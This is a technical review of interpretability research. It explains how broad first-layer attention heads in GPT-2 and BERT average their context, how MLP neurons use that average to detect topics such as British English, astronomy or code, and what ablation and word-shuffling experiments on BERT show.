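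Sharing a single median kernel between heads should make little difference in a text that stays on one subject. If the last 150 tokens all come from an article about comets, an average over the last 40 will probably be similar to one over the last 60. The choice of kernel matters more just after a change of subject, when a shared kernel hides differences between heads. Suppose a text moved from religion to astronomy 50 tokens ago. A kernel that falls by a factor of 2.7 every 40 tokens gives the astronomy part 71% of its weight, while one that takes 60 tokens to fall by the same factor gives it 57%.

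Fixing the current token is a large simplification because the query depends on it. A different token can change the content factors, the denominators and, slightly, the kernel. For example, head 10 gives extra weight to earlier occurrences of the current token, whether that token is "comet" or " the". The head therefore has a separate linear summary for each current token, and the formula describes one of them. The token " the" is a sensible choice because it is so common, but as a stop word it may not be typical of the nouns and verbs around it.

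### How far the independence assumption holds

Words in real text aren't independent, because writers repeat themselves and because dialogue, lists and footnotes each have their own mixture of words. If the content factors of different tokens in a text have an average correlation of ρ, an even kernel over m tokens gives

Var(D) = Var(c) (1/m + (1 − 1/m) ρ)

When m = 50 and the content factor varies by half its mean, a correlation of ρ = 0.05 raises the relative variation of D from 7% to 13%. Even this weak correlation prevents averaging from reducing the variation below 11%, however broad the kernel is.

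But only correlation between the words' content factors matters. If "comet", "orbit" and "psalm" all have ordinary content factors, a text can repeat "comet" thirty times without making D unusual. Grammar may even make D vary less than the formula predicts. English rarely puts two articles next to each other, and most stop words are close to a noun or verb, so stop words are probably spread more evenly than independent draws would be.

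The independence assumption thus gives a reason to expect stable denominators, but their stability has to be measured. Gibson treats the assumption as a simple model that suggests an approximation, which he then checks on real text. Boursier and Boyer likewise acknowledge that readers may doubt whether independent tokens are realistic. In the tasks they study, a model learns from example pairs in its input. These pairs can be drawn independently, so the assumption is more natural there than for consecutive words in an English sentence.

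The measurements cover only six heads in the first layer of one small model, mostly with English web text. Gibson plotted D along the text for only a few examples, partly because calculating it at every position of every text requires a lot of compute.

A set of six denominators also works only for texts that resemble the calibration text, especially in their density of stop words. Gibson suggests calibrating with a programming text when studying code, or grouping texts by their denominators and using a separate set for each group. Either change would make the formula more accurate, but it would also produce several linear summaries, and choosing between them would require knowing the kind of text first.

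The denominators also can't be calculated from the model's weights alone. The weights determine each token's content factor, but D also depends on how often each token occurs in English. Averaging the content factors over the vocabulary wouldn't work, because most of the 50,000 tokens are rare, yet each would count as much as " the" or " of". Under the independence assumption, the expected denominator is the average content factor weighted by frequency, so a table of word frequencies could replace the calibration text.

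## How MLP neurons read the summary to tell contexts apart

For each first-layer neuron in GPT-2 Small, the formula for the six broad heads gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The score is positive if the vectors the heads copy from the token point in roughly the same direction as the neuron's input weights, and negative if they point the opposite way. For a British English neuron, "colour" would have a high score, "color" a negative one, and "of" one near zero.

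The neuron's full input is the weighted average of these scores plus a second term, β:

z = Σ_j K_j g(t_j) + β

Here K_j is the kernel weight, g(t_j) is the score of the token at position j, and β is everything else that reaches the neuron: its constant, the current token and its position, and the output of the other six heads. With the function max(0, z) from the original transformer, the neuron is active only if the average score exceeds −β. A neuron with a negative β therefore stays inactive until the text contains enough high-scoring tokens.

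### Naive Bayes with a threshold

A naive Bayes classifier that had to choose between British and American English would compute a very similar sum:

log [P(British) / P(American)] + Σ_i log [P(w_i | British) / P(w_i | American)]

The first term is the log-odds that the text is British before considering any of its words. Each word then adds the logarithm of how many times more often it occurs in British than in American text. The classifier outputs "British" if the total is above zero.

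Suppose a passage of 50 tokens contains "colour", "favourite", "London" and "baseball" once each, and the other 46 tokens are equally common in both kinds of English. The frequencies below are invented, and the neuron's scores are five times the log-odds.

| Token | Per million words, British | Per million words, American | Log-odds | Neuron's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 100 | 2 | 3.91 | 19.6 |
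| favourite | 60 | 2 | 3.40 | 17.0 |
| London | 300 | 60 | 1.61 | 8.0 |
| baseball | 4 | 80 | −3.00 | −15.0 |
| color | 2 | 100 | −3.91 | −19.6 |
| favorite | 2 | 60 | −3.40 | −17.0 |

The log-odds of the four words add up to 5.93, so the passage favours British English by 375 to 1. The neuron averages its scores over 50 tokens and gets 0.59. If β is −0.3, its input is 0.29 and it is active. With the American spellings "color" and "favorite", the average drops to −0.87, the input is −1.17, and the neuron is inactive.

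In this example, β acts as the prior odds. The average score exceeds 0.3 when the log-odds of the 50 tokens add up to more than 3, so the neuron behaves like a classifier that starts with odds of 20 to 1 against British English. A single "colour" in an otherwise neutral passage is just enough to activate it. If the passage also mentions baseball, the average is only 0.09 and the neuron is inactive, which is the right result for an American article that quotes an English novel.

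GPT-2 uses a smoother function, GELU, which makes the threshold gradual. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a random number from a standard normal distribution is smaller than z. It turns 0.29 into 0.18 and −1.17 into −0.14.

Naive Bayes also sums the evidence from each word, while the head averages it. If a text doubles in length with the same mixture of words, naive Bayes becomes twice as confident, but the neuron's input stays the same. With the decaying kernels of GPT-2's broad heads, the neuron is closest to a naive Bayes classifier that gives older words progressively less weight.

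The comparison with naive Bayes applies only to the form of the calculation, because GPT-2's scores come from training on next-token prediction, not from counting words in labelled texts. Gibson describes the scores as performing naive Bayes classification, but doesn't compare them with log-odds from real British and American text. The scores and log-odds probably agree only roughly, since words with similar value vectors must have similar scores.

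### Finding the neurons

Gibson computed the scores for all 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 Small's first MLP layer and all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, about 154 million scores in total. He then kept the neurons whose 20th-largest score by absolute value exceeded a cutoff. He chose the cutoff, given as 5.0 in an appendix, so that at least 100 neurons would pass.

If the newest tokens each have a kernel weight of 0.02, a single one with a score of 5 changes the neuron's input by only 0.1. But a text about astronomy has many astronomy words, and their contributions add up. Using the 20th-largest score, not the largest, excludes neurons that respond strongly to only a few tokens.

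The rule doesn't account for token frequency, so a neuron can pass because of tokens that almost never occur. Gibson found that most of the selected neurons correspond to topics, but that some have their highest scores on "glitch tokens", odd vocabulary entries that don't look like ordinary words. Weighting each score by the token's frequency might select a somewhat different set of neurons.

The search takes little compute because the model has to process only the calibration text. Earlier searches had to run a model over a large collection of text and record when each neuron was active. All the experiments in the paper took less than ten minutes on one GPU.

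Gibson named the neurons by giving DeepSeek R1, a language model, the 50 highest-scoring tokens for each one. He told it to leave out glitch neurons and anything offensive, and to be "strict in rejecting neurons, but not too strict". He also removed neurons that encode stereotypes about gender or race. The paper doesn't report how many neurons these steps removed, so readers can't tell from the published list what share of the selected neurons have a clear meaning.

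### British English, astronomy and code

Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Its 50 highest-scoring tokens include "colour", "behaviour", "whilst", "London", "Sydney", "NHS" and "£". The 50 lowest include "color", "behavior", "gotten", "mom", "Texas", "baseball" and "GOP". The neuron was inactive on the calibration text, so Gibson could not have found it by looking at which neurons that text activated.

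The three highest-scoring tokens, "pract", "foc" and "recogn", look out of place, probably because of how GPT-2 splits words. "Recognize" is a single token and is among the lowest-scoring ones, whereas "recognise" is rarer in the training text and GPT-2 seems to split it into "recogn" and "ise". A fragment can therefore be better evidence of British spelling than many whole words, so a neuron's highest-scoring tokens aren't always the ones a person would choose.

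Other neurons respond to a topic, a style or a genre:

| Neuron | Kind of text | Some high-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 508 | Astronomy | Jupiter, telescope, galaxies, comet, Hubble |
| 1498 | Computer code | import, config, array, Java, static |
| 2533 | Older literary prose | upon, hath, morrow, seldom, mankind |
| 760 | Informal writing | kinda, annoying, weird, anyway, sigh |
| 964 | Food and restaurants | menu, sauce, chicken, delicious, pizza |

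Neuron 1710 responds to religious texts. More than a dozen of the listed neurons respond to programming, including separate ones for Java, web development and command-line scripts. Their scores overlap heavily, but each score is a different weighted sum of the same summary, so together the neurons could distinguish kinds of code that a single neuron would not.

Some labels are less convincing. DeepSeek R1 assigns neuron 1382 to medical symptoms, but its tokens include "famous", "surprising", "Genius" and "disappears" as well as "headache", "malaria" and "blindness". Neuron 1408 has the label "Sports Strategy and Analysis", but its tokens "England", "£", "favour", "centre" and "goals" suggest British football reports.

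One neuron can also respond to more than one kind of text. Neuron 1768 has high scores for "array" and "config" as well as for "mana" and "spawn", which come from video games. Because its input is a weighted sum, enough words from one set can make up for a lack of the other. The neuron could therefore be active on either code or text about games, and a later layer would need other neurons to distinguish them.

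### How accurate the formula is

Gibson tested the formula against what the six heads contribute. For each position in a text, he ran the model separately with only that token replaced by " the". He then multiplied the combined output of the six heads by the neuron's input weights. He didn't use the calibration text in the evaluation.

Over 1,000 random texts from OpenWebText, the median correlation between the true and predicted contributions was 0.9485 across the context-sensitive neurons. The median fraction of variance unexplained was 0.1426. This is the total squared error of the predictions, divided by the total squared error of always guessing the average:

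FVU = Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

where y is the true contribution, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values.

A correlation of 0.9485 means that 10% of the variance would remain unexplained after correcting the predictions with the best fixed scale and offset, compared with the reported 14%. The medians may come from different neurons, but the gap suggests that about 30% of the squared error is systematic and that a fixed scale and offset for each neuron could remove it. Gibson reports a small systematic bias in some neurons, which he cannot explain.

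In the example plots, the formula works well for the astronomy neuron on texts with ordinary amounts of stop words. For neuron 1710, it consistently underestimates the contribution on the Bible, which has an unusual density of stop words. A wrong softmax denominator would cause this kind of error, which could put an input near the threshold on the wrong side.

The correlation of 0.9485 covers only the six heads' contribution to a neuron's input, with " the" as the current token, so it doesn't measure how well the formula predicts the neuron's activity. The neuron's constant, the other six heads and the actual current token also affect its input, and the nonlinear function then acts on that input. For instance, an astronomy neuron might be active at the word "telescope" because of that word alone.

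Before the paper, Gibson had tried to predict the whole input of neuron 1710 with an earlier version of the approximation. The predictions roughly tracked the true values and were mostly right about whether the neuron was active, but at individual positions they were too high or too low by about 0.5. Errors of this size could matter a great deal for a neuron whose input is close to its threshold.

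The test also doesn't show that the labels are right, because a formula made from the model's own weights can predict a neuron's input accurately whether the neuron responds to British English or to nothing recognisable. The evidence for the labels is the lists of tokens and, for a few neurons, a comparison of a text that should activate the neuron with one that shouldn't.

### From detecting a context to using it

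The paper reports no causal test in its main text or method appendices. Gibson didn't switch off the broad heads to see which neurons became inactive, or switch off a neuron to see whether GPT-2's predictions got worse.

This gap is small for the step from heads to neuron. The heads' output is one of the terms in the neuron's input, so removing it would change the input by exactly the amount Gibson measured, apart from the effect on LayerNorm. Whether the neuron would then switch off depends on the other terms. The gap is larger after the neuron, because nothing in the paper shows that later layers use the information that a text is British.

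Neurons 300 and 704 show why that needs testing. Both respond to British English and have the same highest-scoring tokens, but Gibson noted before the paper that the vectors they add to the residual stream point in opposite directions. He suggested that these might partly cancel, which would keep the combined output from getting too large. If so, someone who looked at only one of the neurons would overestimate its effect on the rest of the model.

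Better causal evidence comes from other models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probing to find neurons for contexts such as the language of a text in a wide range of language models. Sparse probing trains a simple classifier on the activations of one or a few neurons. Removing a single language neuron could make a model much worse at predicting text in that language.

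In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied one of these neurons, which responds to German. It is neuron 669 in layer 3 of Pythia 70M, a 70-million-parameter model. They recorded 10,000 activations on German text and 10,000 on English, all from the European Parliament, so that the two sets differed in language much more than in subject. A classifier using a single threshold on the neuron's activation reached an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 means no errors.

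To test whether the model uses the neuron, they fixed its activation at its average on English text, so the later layers received the signal for English even when the text was German. In the fully trained model, the loss on German text rose by over 10%, a large effect for one neuron.

They then separated the neuron's direct effect on the predictions from its indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, they changed the neuron but kept all later components at the values they had in the normal run. The neuron directly raises the probability of common German tokens and has almost no direct effect on common English ones. Its indirect effect goes through later neurons that detect the beginning of a frequent German sequence and predict how it continues, but only if the German neuron is active.

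The indirect effect was clearest for 189 three-token German sequences. By the end of training, removing the German neuron more than doubled the loss on them. Quirke and colleagues selected these sequences because the neuron mattered for them, so the figure doesn't apply to German phrases in general.

To check the sequences, they put each one after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most common German tokens, so the prompt had German vocabulary but no German sentence structure. If the German neuron still matters after such a prompt, common German words in random order must be enough to activate it. A neuron with a linear summary as its input would behave this way, though the experiment doesn't show which heads supplied the input.

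The same study shows that a neuron can detect a context without being important to the model. At some point in training, 229 neurons in this small model could distinguish German from English with an F1 score of at least 0.85. Most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss when Quirke and colleagues removed them, and many soon lost the ability. Even neuron 669 had a score of 0.9 early on, when removing it barely changed the predictions, and the model came to depend on it gradually.

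Gibson's neurons could be like neuron 669 or like the other 228. Quirke and colleagues traced the effects of a neuron in a later layer of a different model forwards, while Gibson traced a neuron's input backwards. Nobody in this work has done both for the same neuron. Switching off neuron 704 while GPT-2 reads British text would be an easy way to start.

### Attention heads and next-word neurons

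In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) looked for "next-token neurons" in the last few layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models and tested their link to attention heads. Each of these neurons raises the probability of one particular token. To measure how strongly a head activates such a neuron, the researchers multiplied the head's output by the neuron's input weights, as Gibson did for his six heads.

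In GPT-2 Large, a neuron that predicts the word "number" is active in several kinds of phrase. One head contributes strongly to its activation in phrases such as "debuted at number one", and another in phrases such as "passport number".

When Neo and colleagues switched off a head, the probability of the predicted token fell more on prompts where they had classified the head as active. The difference was statistically significant in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, but the changes in probability were small. The researchers suggest that other heads may respond to the same phrases or compensate for the missing head.

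They also had GPT-4 describe when each head was active and then use the description to classify new prompts. In GPT-2 Large, its average score was 0.575, where guessing would give about 0.5. So a typical head is hard to describe this way, although some have convincing descriptions.

This is causal evidence that heads affect predictions in particular contexts, but it probably isn't evidence about broad heads. "Passport number" depends on neighbouring words, which a local head can find. The method may even select against broad heads, because Neo and colleagues cut words from the start of each prompt for as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its activation. They cut one news article down to "while baseball stadiums can come and" (the predicted next word was "go"), which left little text for a broad head to average.

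### Dataset illusions

Interpreting a neuron by the texts that activate it most can be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT-base. For each "neuron", they looked at the ten sentences with the highest values in each dataset. Their neurons are the 768 numbers in the final vector at the CLS token, not MLP neurons.

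Among Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they were about people taking out documents, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who looked at only one dataset would have found a clear and consistent interpretation that failed on the others.

Across the four datasets, the neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns each. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of sets drawn at random. But they also both found one in 82% of the sets when random directions in the same space replaced the neurons. A clear pattern among the top sentences therefore doesn't show that a neuron has a special role.

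They give three causes. Each dataset covers only a small part of what people write, so its top sentences come from its own region of BERT's vector space. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be alike. And annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

Gibson argues that his method is less vulnerable because it finds properties of the model, not of a dataset. He is largely right about the first cause. The formula scores every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that don't occur in a given dataset. If neuron 704 also responded strongly to cooking words, they would appear in its list even if no one had tested it on recipes. The calibration text affects the scores only through the six denominators.

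A problem similar to the second cause could arise in the weights. Related words have similar value vectors, so the highest-scoring tokens for a random direction might also look like a topic. Gibson's cutoff offers some protection, since a neuron passes only if it has at least 20 large scores, and a random direction of the same length might have fewer. He doesn't report running the procedure on random directions, which would show how many pass and how many of those get a plausible label.

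Human or automated interpretation is also a source of error. The 50 tokens given to DeepSeek R1 are 0.1% of the vocabulary, and they may not be the ones that contribute most in real text. For example, a token with a score of 20 that occurs once in 2,000 tokens adds 0.01 to the average, while a token with a score of 1 that makes up 2% of the text adds 0.02 but would never be on the list.

The scores also cover only one part of the neuron's input. A neuron that responds to British contexts through the broad heads could respond to something unrelated through the local heads or the current token. Running the model on varied text would reveal this. The two methods have different weaknesses, so a label that passes both tests is much more credible than a label that passes only one.

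### The same step in BERT

None of the BERT studies discussed so far follows the output of a broad head into an MLP neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT's final vector, eleven layers after the first. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) uses synthetic inputs to avoid relying on one dataset, but it studies which words BERT's neurons encode, not where the neurons get their information.

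Gibson's calculation should be possible in BERT's first layer, because BERT also adds learned position embeddings to its token embeddings, though the kernel would have to include the segment embeddings. The sentence-wide head attends almost evenly within its sentence, so its denominator should be nearly constant, and its output should be at least as close to a linear summary as those of GPT-2's broad heads.

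In GPT-2, a British English neuron could become active only after some British words had appeared. BERT's heads also attend to later tokens, so the word "colour" in the last line of a paragraph could help activate the neuron at the first word.

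## What happens in BERT when attention is made uniform or word order is lost

A head that averages a paragraph makes the average available to every later layer, but those layers may not use it. To test whether BERT depends on something a head does, researchers have to change that behavior and measure what gets worse. Between 2019 and 2022, three groups ran large experiments of this kind on BERT and its close relatives. One made the attention of some heads uniform, one gave heads the same attention pattern for every text, and one removed word order from the training text. None of them set out to study broad heads, so their results bear on averaging only indirectly.

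### Turning a head into an averager

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, studied uncased BERT-base after fine-tuning (further training on a single task). They used seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. In five, the model compares two sentences, for example to decide whether they mean the same thing (MRPC, QQP) or whether one follows from the other (RTE, MNLI). In QNLI it decides whether a sentence answers a question, and in SST-2 whether a sentence from a film review is positive.

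They first labelled about 400 attention maps by hand, each showing one head's weights on one text. They then trained an image classifier on the labels and used it to sort the heads' maps into five classes:

| Class | Where the attention goes |
|---|---|
| Vertical | Mainly to CLS and SEP |
| Diagonal | To the previous or next token |
| Vertical and diagonal | A mixture of both |
| Block | To the tokens of the same sentence |
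| Heterogeneous | Varies with the text, without a clear structure |

The block class matches the sentence-wide head that Vig had described a few months earlier. Kovaleva and colleagues describe the class as "more-or-less uniform attention to all tokens in a sequence" in a summary of their paper republished by TOPBOTS. They considered only heterogeneous heads likely to capture meaningful links between words, and these made up at most 32% to 61% of heads, depending on the task. A block head doesn't link particular words, but its average could still reveal the topic of a text.

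To disable a head, they set all its attention weights to 1/L, where L is the number of tokens in the input. The head then outputs the plain average that an ideal broad head would compute. They chose this over deleting the head because it removes the learned attention pattern but still lets information flow through the head. The experiment therefore measures how well BERT works with one head replaced by a plain average.

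In every task, disabling some heads lowered the score and disabling others raised it. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 percentage points on STS-B, a test of sentence similarity, to 1.2 on MRPC. On MRPC and RTE, disabling a random head raised the score on average.

They also disabled all twelve heads in a layer at once. Disabling the first layer raised the RTE score by 3.2 points. On QNLI and MNLI, disabling a layer lowered the score by up to 0.2 points. The first-layer result fits the suggestion in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* that simple averaging could replace BERT's first-layer heads. With averaging in the first layer, each position still has its own token in the residual stream, and the eleven later layers can still attend selectively. But the gain is weak evidence that averaging is better, since RTE has only 277 validation examples and 3.2 points is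 about nine of them.

The models for STS-B and RTE did rely on the same two heads, head 1 in the fourth layer and head 12 in the second. These heads give high weights to words that appear in both sentences, and shared words are a useful clue to whether the sentences are similar. An even average is a poor substitute because each token in a 60-token input gets less than 2% of the weight.

By contrast, two heads seemed to link words like "agitated" to the person who feels the emotion, but disabling either one didn't lower accuracy on any task. An attention pattern can therefore look meaningful even when the fine-tuned model performs just as well without it, and the same could be true of a broad pattern.

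### Why the test says little about broad heads

If a head already attends evenly to the whole input, setting its weights to 1/L changes nothing, so the score stays the same even if every later layer depends on the head. A head that averages over a single sentence changes more when the input has two sentences. If they are equally long, half of its attention moves to the other sentence, and it outputs an average of both. On SST-2, where the input is a single sentence, its output would hardly change.

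Heads that attend mostly to SEP normally add little to the residual stream, as Kobayashi and colleagues found, but with uniform attention they would add an average of the whole text. If BERT then scores lower, the cause could be this new average interfering with later layers rather than the loss of anything BERT needed.

Removing heads one at a time also misses redundancy. Kovaleva and colleagues suggest that many heads have functional duplicates, which could take over when one is disabled. Broad heads are likely candidates for such duplication, since several heads in BERT's first layer have high entropy and may average much the same text. Measuring their combined contribution would require deleting the whole group's output at once.

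Fine-tuning probably doesn't explain the results for early layers. Kovaleva and colleagues compared attention maps before and after fine-tuning and found that the last two layers changed the most in every task except QQP. So the first layer's broad heads are probably much the same in the fine-tuned models as in the original.

### Constant attention and uniform attention

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, also removed the influence of the text on attention, but they kept more of each head's habits. They ran a head on many texts, recorded its attention weights, and averaged them entry by entry:

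C = (1/|D|) Σ_e A_e

A_e is the head's table of attention weights on text e, and |D| is the number of texts. C then replaced the head's own weights for every input. For example, a head that gave the previous token 80% of its attention on average now gave it 80% in every text, whatever the token was.

The resulting pattern is constant, but it needn't be uniform. The toy value vectors from earlier, (3, 0) for "dog", (0, 3) for "bites" and (3, 6) for "man", show the difference in the output at "bites":

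| Fixed attention pattern | "dog bites man" | "man bites dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Even over all three tokens | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| All on the previous token | (3, 0) | (3, 6) |

Uniform attention and attention to the previous token are both patterns that don't depend on the words, and in the first layer both produce linear summaries. Only uniform attention discards word order and produces a bag of words, while attention to the previous token preserves the difference between "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog."

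A broad head needn't be constant, either. If it gives extra weight to stop words, its pattern changes with every text. A sentence-wide head's pattern also shifts with the boundary between the sentences. If the first sentence has 10 tokens in one text and 20 in another, the averaged pattern has a blurred edge. Hassid and colleagues prevented this by always placing the middle SEP token at the centre of the input, so a sentence-wide head should keep nearly the same pattern when they make it constant.

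Most of the constant patterns were far from uniform, so a model with constant attention is very different from one made of averaging heads. In RoBERTa-base, Facebook's retrained version of BERT, about 90% of the patterns had a diagonal, meaning tokens attended mostly to themselves or their neighbours. About 40% put most of their weight on CLS or SEP, sometimes together with a diagonal.

### How much constant attention costs

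Hassid and colleagues tested two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa (a later model from Microsoft). They left the models' weights unchanged and trained a small classifier on the vectors from all layers. When every head's attention was held constant, scores on six tasks fell by 8% on average. They report a largest drop of 20%, but this must mean percentage points, because RoBERTa-base's score for judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) fell by about a third, from 0.47 to 0.31.

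With half the heads constant, the models lost almost no performance, and BERT-base improved slightly in some cases. To choose which heads to make constant, the researchers let each head mix its normal and constant attention, trained the proportions, and picked the heads that relied least on normal attention. When all heads were constant, models with higher original scores lost more. BERT was the weakest of the three models, so its tolerance for constant attention may not carry over to better ones.

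The 8% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well the models do with no attention. Hassid and colleagues tested this in RoBERTa-base by setting all attention weights to zero. The last column below shows the share of the resulting drop in score that constant attention avoids. These shares are approximate because the scores are given to only two decimals.

| Task | Normal attention | Constant attention | No attention | Share of loss avoided |
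|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of people, places, etc. (NER) | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Parts of speech (POS) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Positive or negative reviews (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |

Constant attention works best for recognising names and tagging parts of speech, where a word's neighbours are usually the best evidence and a diagonal pattern attends to them. It works worst on MNLI, where the model has to compare particular words across two sentences.

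The classifier explains how BERT can score 0.80 on film reviews without any attention. For tasks about whole texts, it takes a learned weighted average of the token vectors in each layer. This combines information across the text as a broad head would, so the classifier can judge a review by its words even if no information has moved between positions. The score is close to the 80.7% that Arora and colleagues got from plain word counts on similar sentences. If the classifier had to use a single position, such as CLS, the model would need attention heads to bring the evidence there.

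Hassid and colleagues did not test uniform attention. In the closest pattern they tested, every head weighted tokens by the series 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, moving outward from the current token. This raised the score for names from 0.57 to 0.77, but it did no better than zero attention on film reviews or MNLI. The classifier already averages the tokens in those two tasks, so another weighted average may add little.

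The constant patterns hurt performance more when the models had to fill in masked words. Log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from about 2 to between 3 and 3.5. If the logarithm is natural, the effective number of plausible words for each gap grew to roughly three to four and a half times what it was before. Hassid and colleagues suspect that the models are so specialised in this task that they adapt badly to any change. They point to ELECTRA, a model trained to spot replaced words, whose error rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA was much worse at the task to begin with. Filling a gap may also require more selective attention than choosing between two or three labels.

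Fixing a broad head's attention pattern changes almost nothing if the pattern already varies little between texts. The losses therefore come mainly from heads whose patterns normally change with the text. The losses could be the same whether a model depends heavily on its broad heads or doesn't use them.

### Pre-training on shuffled sentences

A more drastic test of how much word order matters removes it before the model learns anything. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa-base from scratch on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia, after shuffling every sentence so that no word stayed in its original place. In other versions, they kept groups of two, three or four neighbouring words together. They then fine-tuned each model in normal word order on GLUE and on PAWS, a paraphrase test that includes sentences with nearly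 the same words but different meanings.

Shuffling a sentence leaves its bag of words unchanged, so if averages were all the model needed, shuffling should cost very little.

| Pre-training text | SST-2 | QNLI | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.8 | 92.5 | 86.1 | 94.5 |
| Shuffled in groups of four words | 92.5 | 91.7 | 83.8 | 94.3 |
| Shuffled word by word | 90.4 | 89.1 | 82.6 | 89.7 |
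| Words drawn at random by frequency | 83.2 | 66.9 | 71.9 | 58.6 |
| Normal, but no position embeddings | 83.2 | 77.6 | 63.4 | 57.2 |

On average, shuffling every word lowered scores by 3.3 percentage points. Drawing words at random from the whole corpus, which also destroys the information about which words occur together, lowered them by 18. A shuffled sentence about comets still contains "orbit" and "telescope", and having such words together was apparently enough to provide most of the benefit of pre-training. A broad head can supply this kind of information, but the result doesn't show that broad heads did, because a focused head can still attend to "telescope" wherever it appears in a shuffled sentence.

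Without position embeddings, the model can't use word order at all, and it did little better than one with random initial weights on most tasks. All mask symbols in an input then start with the same vector and receive the same updates, so the model has to make the same prediction for every masked word. It also can't tell which words belong to the same sentence. These limitations explain the low scores more simply than the idea that bags of words aren't useful. Shuffling text within sentences keeps each sentence's words close together, so position embeddings remain useful. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled words across the model's whole input, the scores fell below those for sentence-level shuffling but were still much better than without position embeddings.

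A model pre-trained on shuffled text can still learn about word order when it is fine-tuned on normal text. To measure this effect, the fine-tuning text was shuffled too, and the models were tested on normal sentences. Accuracy fell only slightly on QQP and QNLI, which suggests that these tasks hardly require word order. It fell noticeably on the other tasks, so the models must have learned some word order when fine-tuned on normal text.

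The gap was much larger on grammar tests that the models took without any further training. They had to choose between singular and plural verbs in sentences where another noun stood between the subject and the verb. The normal model was right 91% of the time and the fully shuffled one 59%, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

However, shuffling helped on one test, in which a classifier had to identify a word in a sentence from the model's final layer. The classifier succeeded 64% of the time with the shuffled model and 32% with the normal one. Normal training therefore seems to make the bag of words harder to recover from the final layer, but the test didn't examine the first layer, where BERT's broadest heads are.

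### Order that survived the shuffling

*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that the shuffled text still contained traces of word order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a split word, such as "sap" and "iens" from "Sapiens", stayed adjacent and in order. The model could therefore learn from its position embeddings that adjacent tokens matter.

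Short sentences also keep some of their order by chance when shuffled. If no word may stay in place, "dog bites man" can only become "bites man dog" or "man dog bites", and both keep a pair of adjacent words from the original.

Ravishankar and colleagues measured the effect of word pieces by training much smaller models and shuffling tokens instead of words. The position embeddings then contained less information about order, but some remained, which they traced to sentence length. Short sentences, such as "thank you", use different words from long ones, so knowing a word helps predict how near the end of the sentence is. In artificial text with randomly drawn words, the position embeddings became informative only if short and long sentences had different word frequencies.

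In the fully shuffled model, the token a head attended to most was often an adjacent one, even in the first layer. Training on shuffled sentences therefore didn't produce a model whose heads all average their context, so uniform attention alone can't explain its good scores.

The other objection is that a small loss on GLUE may only mean that a task is easy. Kovaleva and colleagues had already found that BERT with random initial weights reached 80.5% on SST-2 after fine-tuning alone, compared with 92% for the pre-trained model. This objection applies to all three sets of experiments, since they all rely on GLUE tasks.

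Ravishankar and colleagues therefore ran the models on harder tests. Shuffling cost as little on COPA and one other test as it had on GLUE, but the losses on most of the rest were larger:

| Test | Normal | Shuffled word by word |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the cause or effect of an event (COPA) | 61.6 | 59.7 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 77.6 | 72.4 |
| Filling in a missing name in a news story (ReCoRD) | 73.5 | 61.1 |
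| Finding what a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 73.5 | 62.9 |
| The same, with easy examples filtered out (WinoGrande) | 62.9 | 55.7 |

In one example of the pronoun task, "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him," the word "he" refers to Sid. Swapping the two names changes the answer but not the bag of words. An even average can't distinguish the two sentences, so the model needs other heads to resolve the pronoun.

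Such cases may be rare in ordinary text. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a language model to put the words of shuffled sentences back into the most likely order. Shuffling alone lowered scores on nearly all GLUE tasks, but after this repair the loss was small or absent. So the words of a sentence often determine their order. But a broad head's output is still not equivalent to the sentence. The language model started with the exact words, which are hard to recover from the head's 64 numbers, and it had learned English word order from normal text.

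Later work has not settled why shuffling hurts performance so little. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) tested the same models on word analogies and found that shuffling changed their scores only slightly, sometimes improving them. It lists several possible explanations, including easy tasks and incomplete shuffling, and notes that none has been widely validated.

### Removing the broad heads themselves

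None of these experiments deletes the output of BERT's broad heads while leaving the other heads alone. Such an experiment could choose the heads by their attention entropy, excluding SEP so that attention sinks don't distort the result, and then replace each head's output with its average over many texts. This would remove the information specific to each text but keep the constant part of the output, which later layers may depend on. Removing an equal number of focused heads from the same layers would serve as a control.

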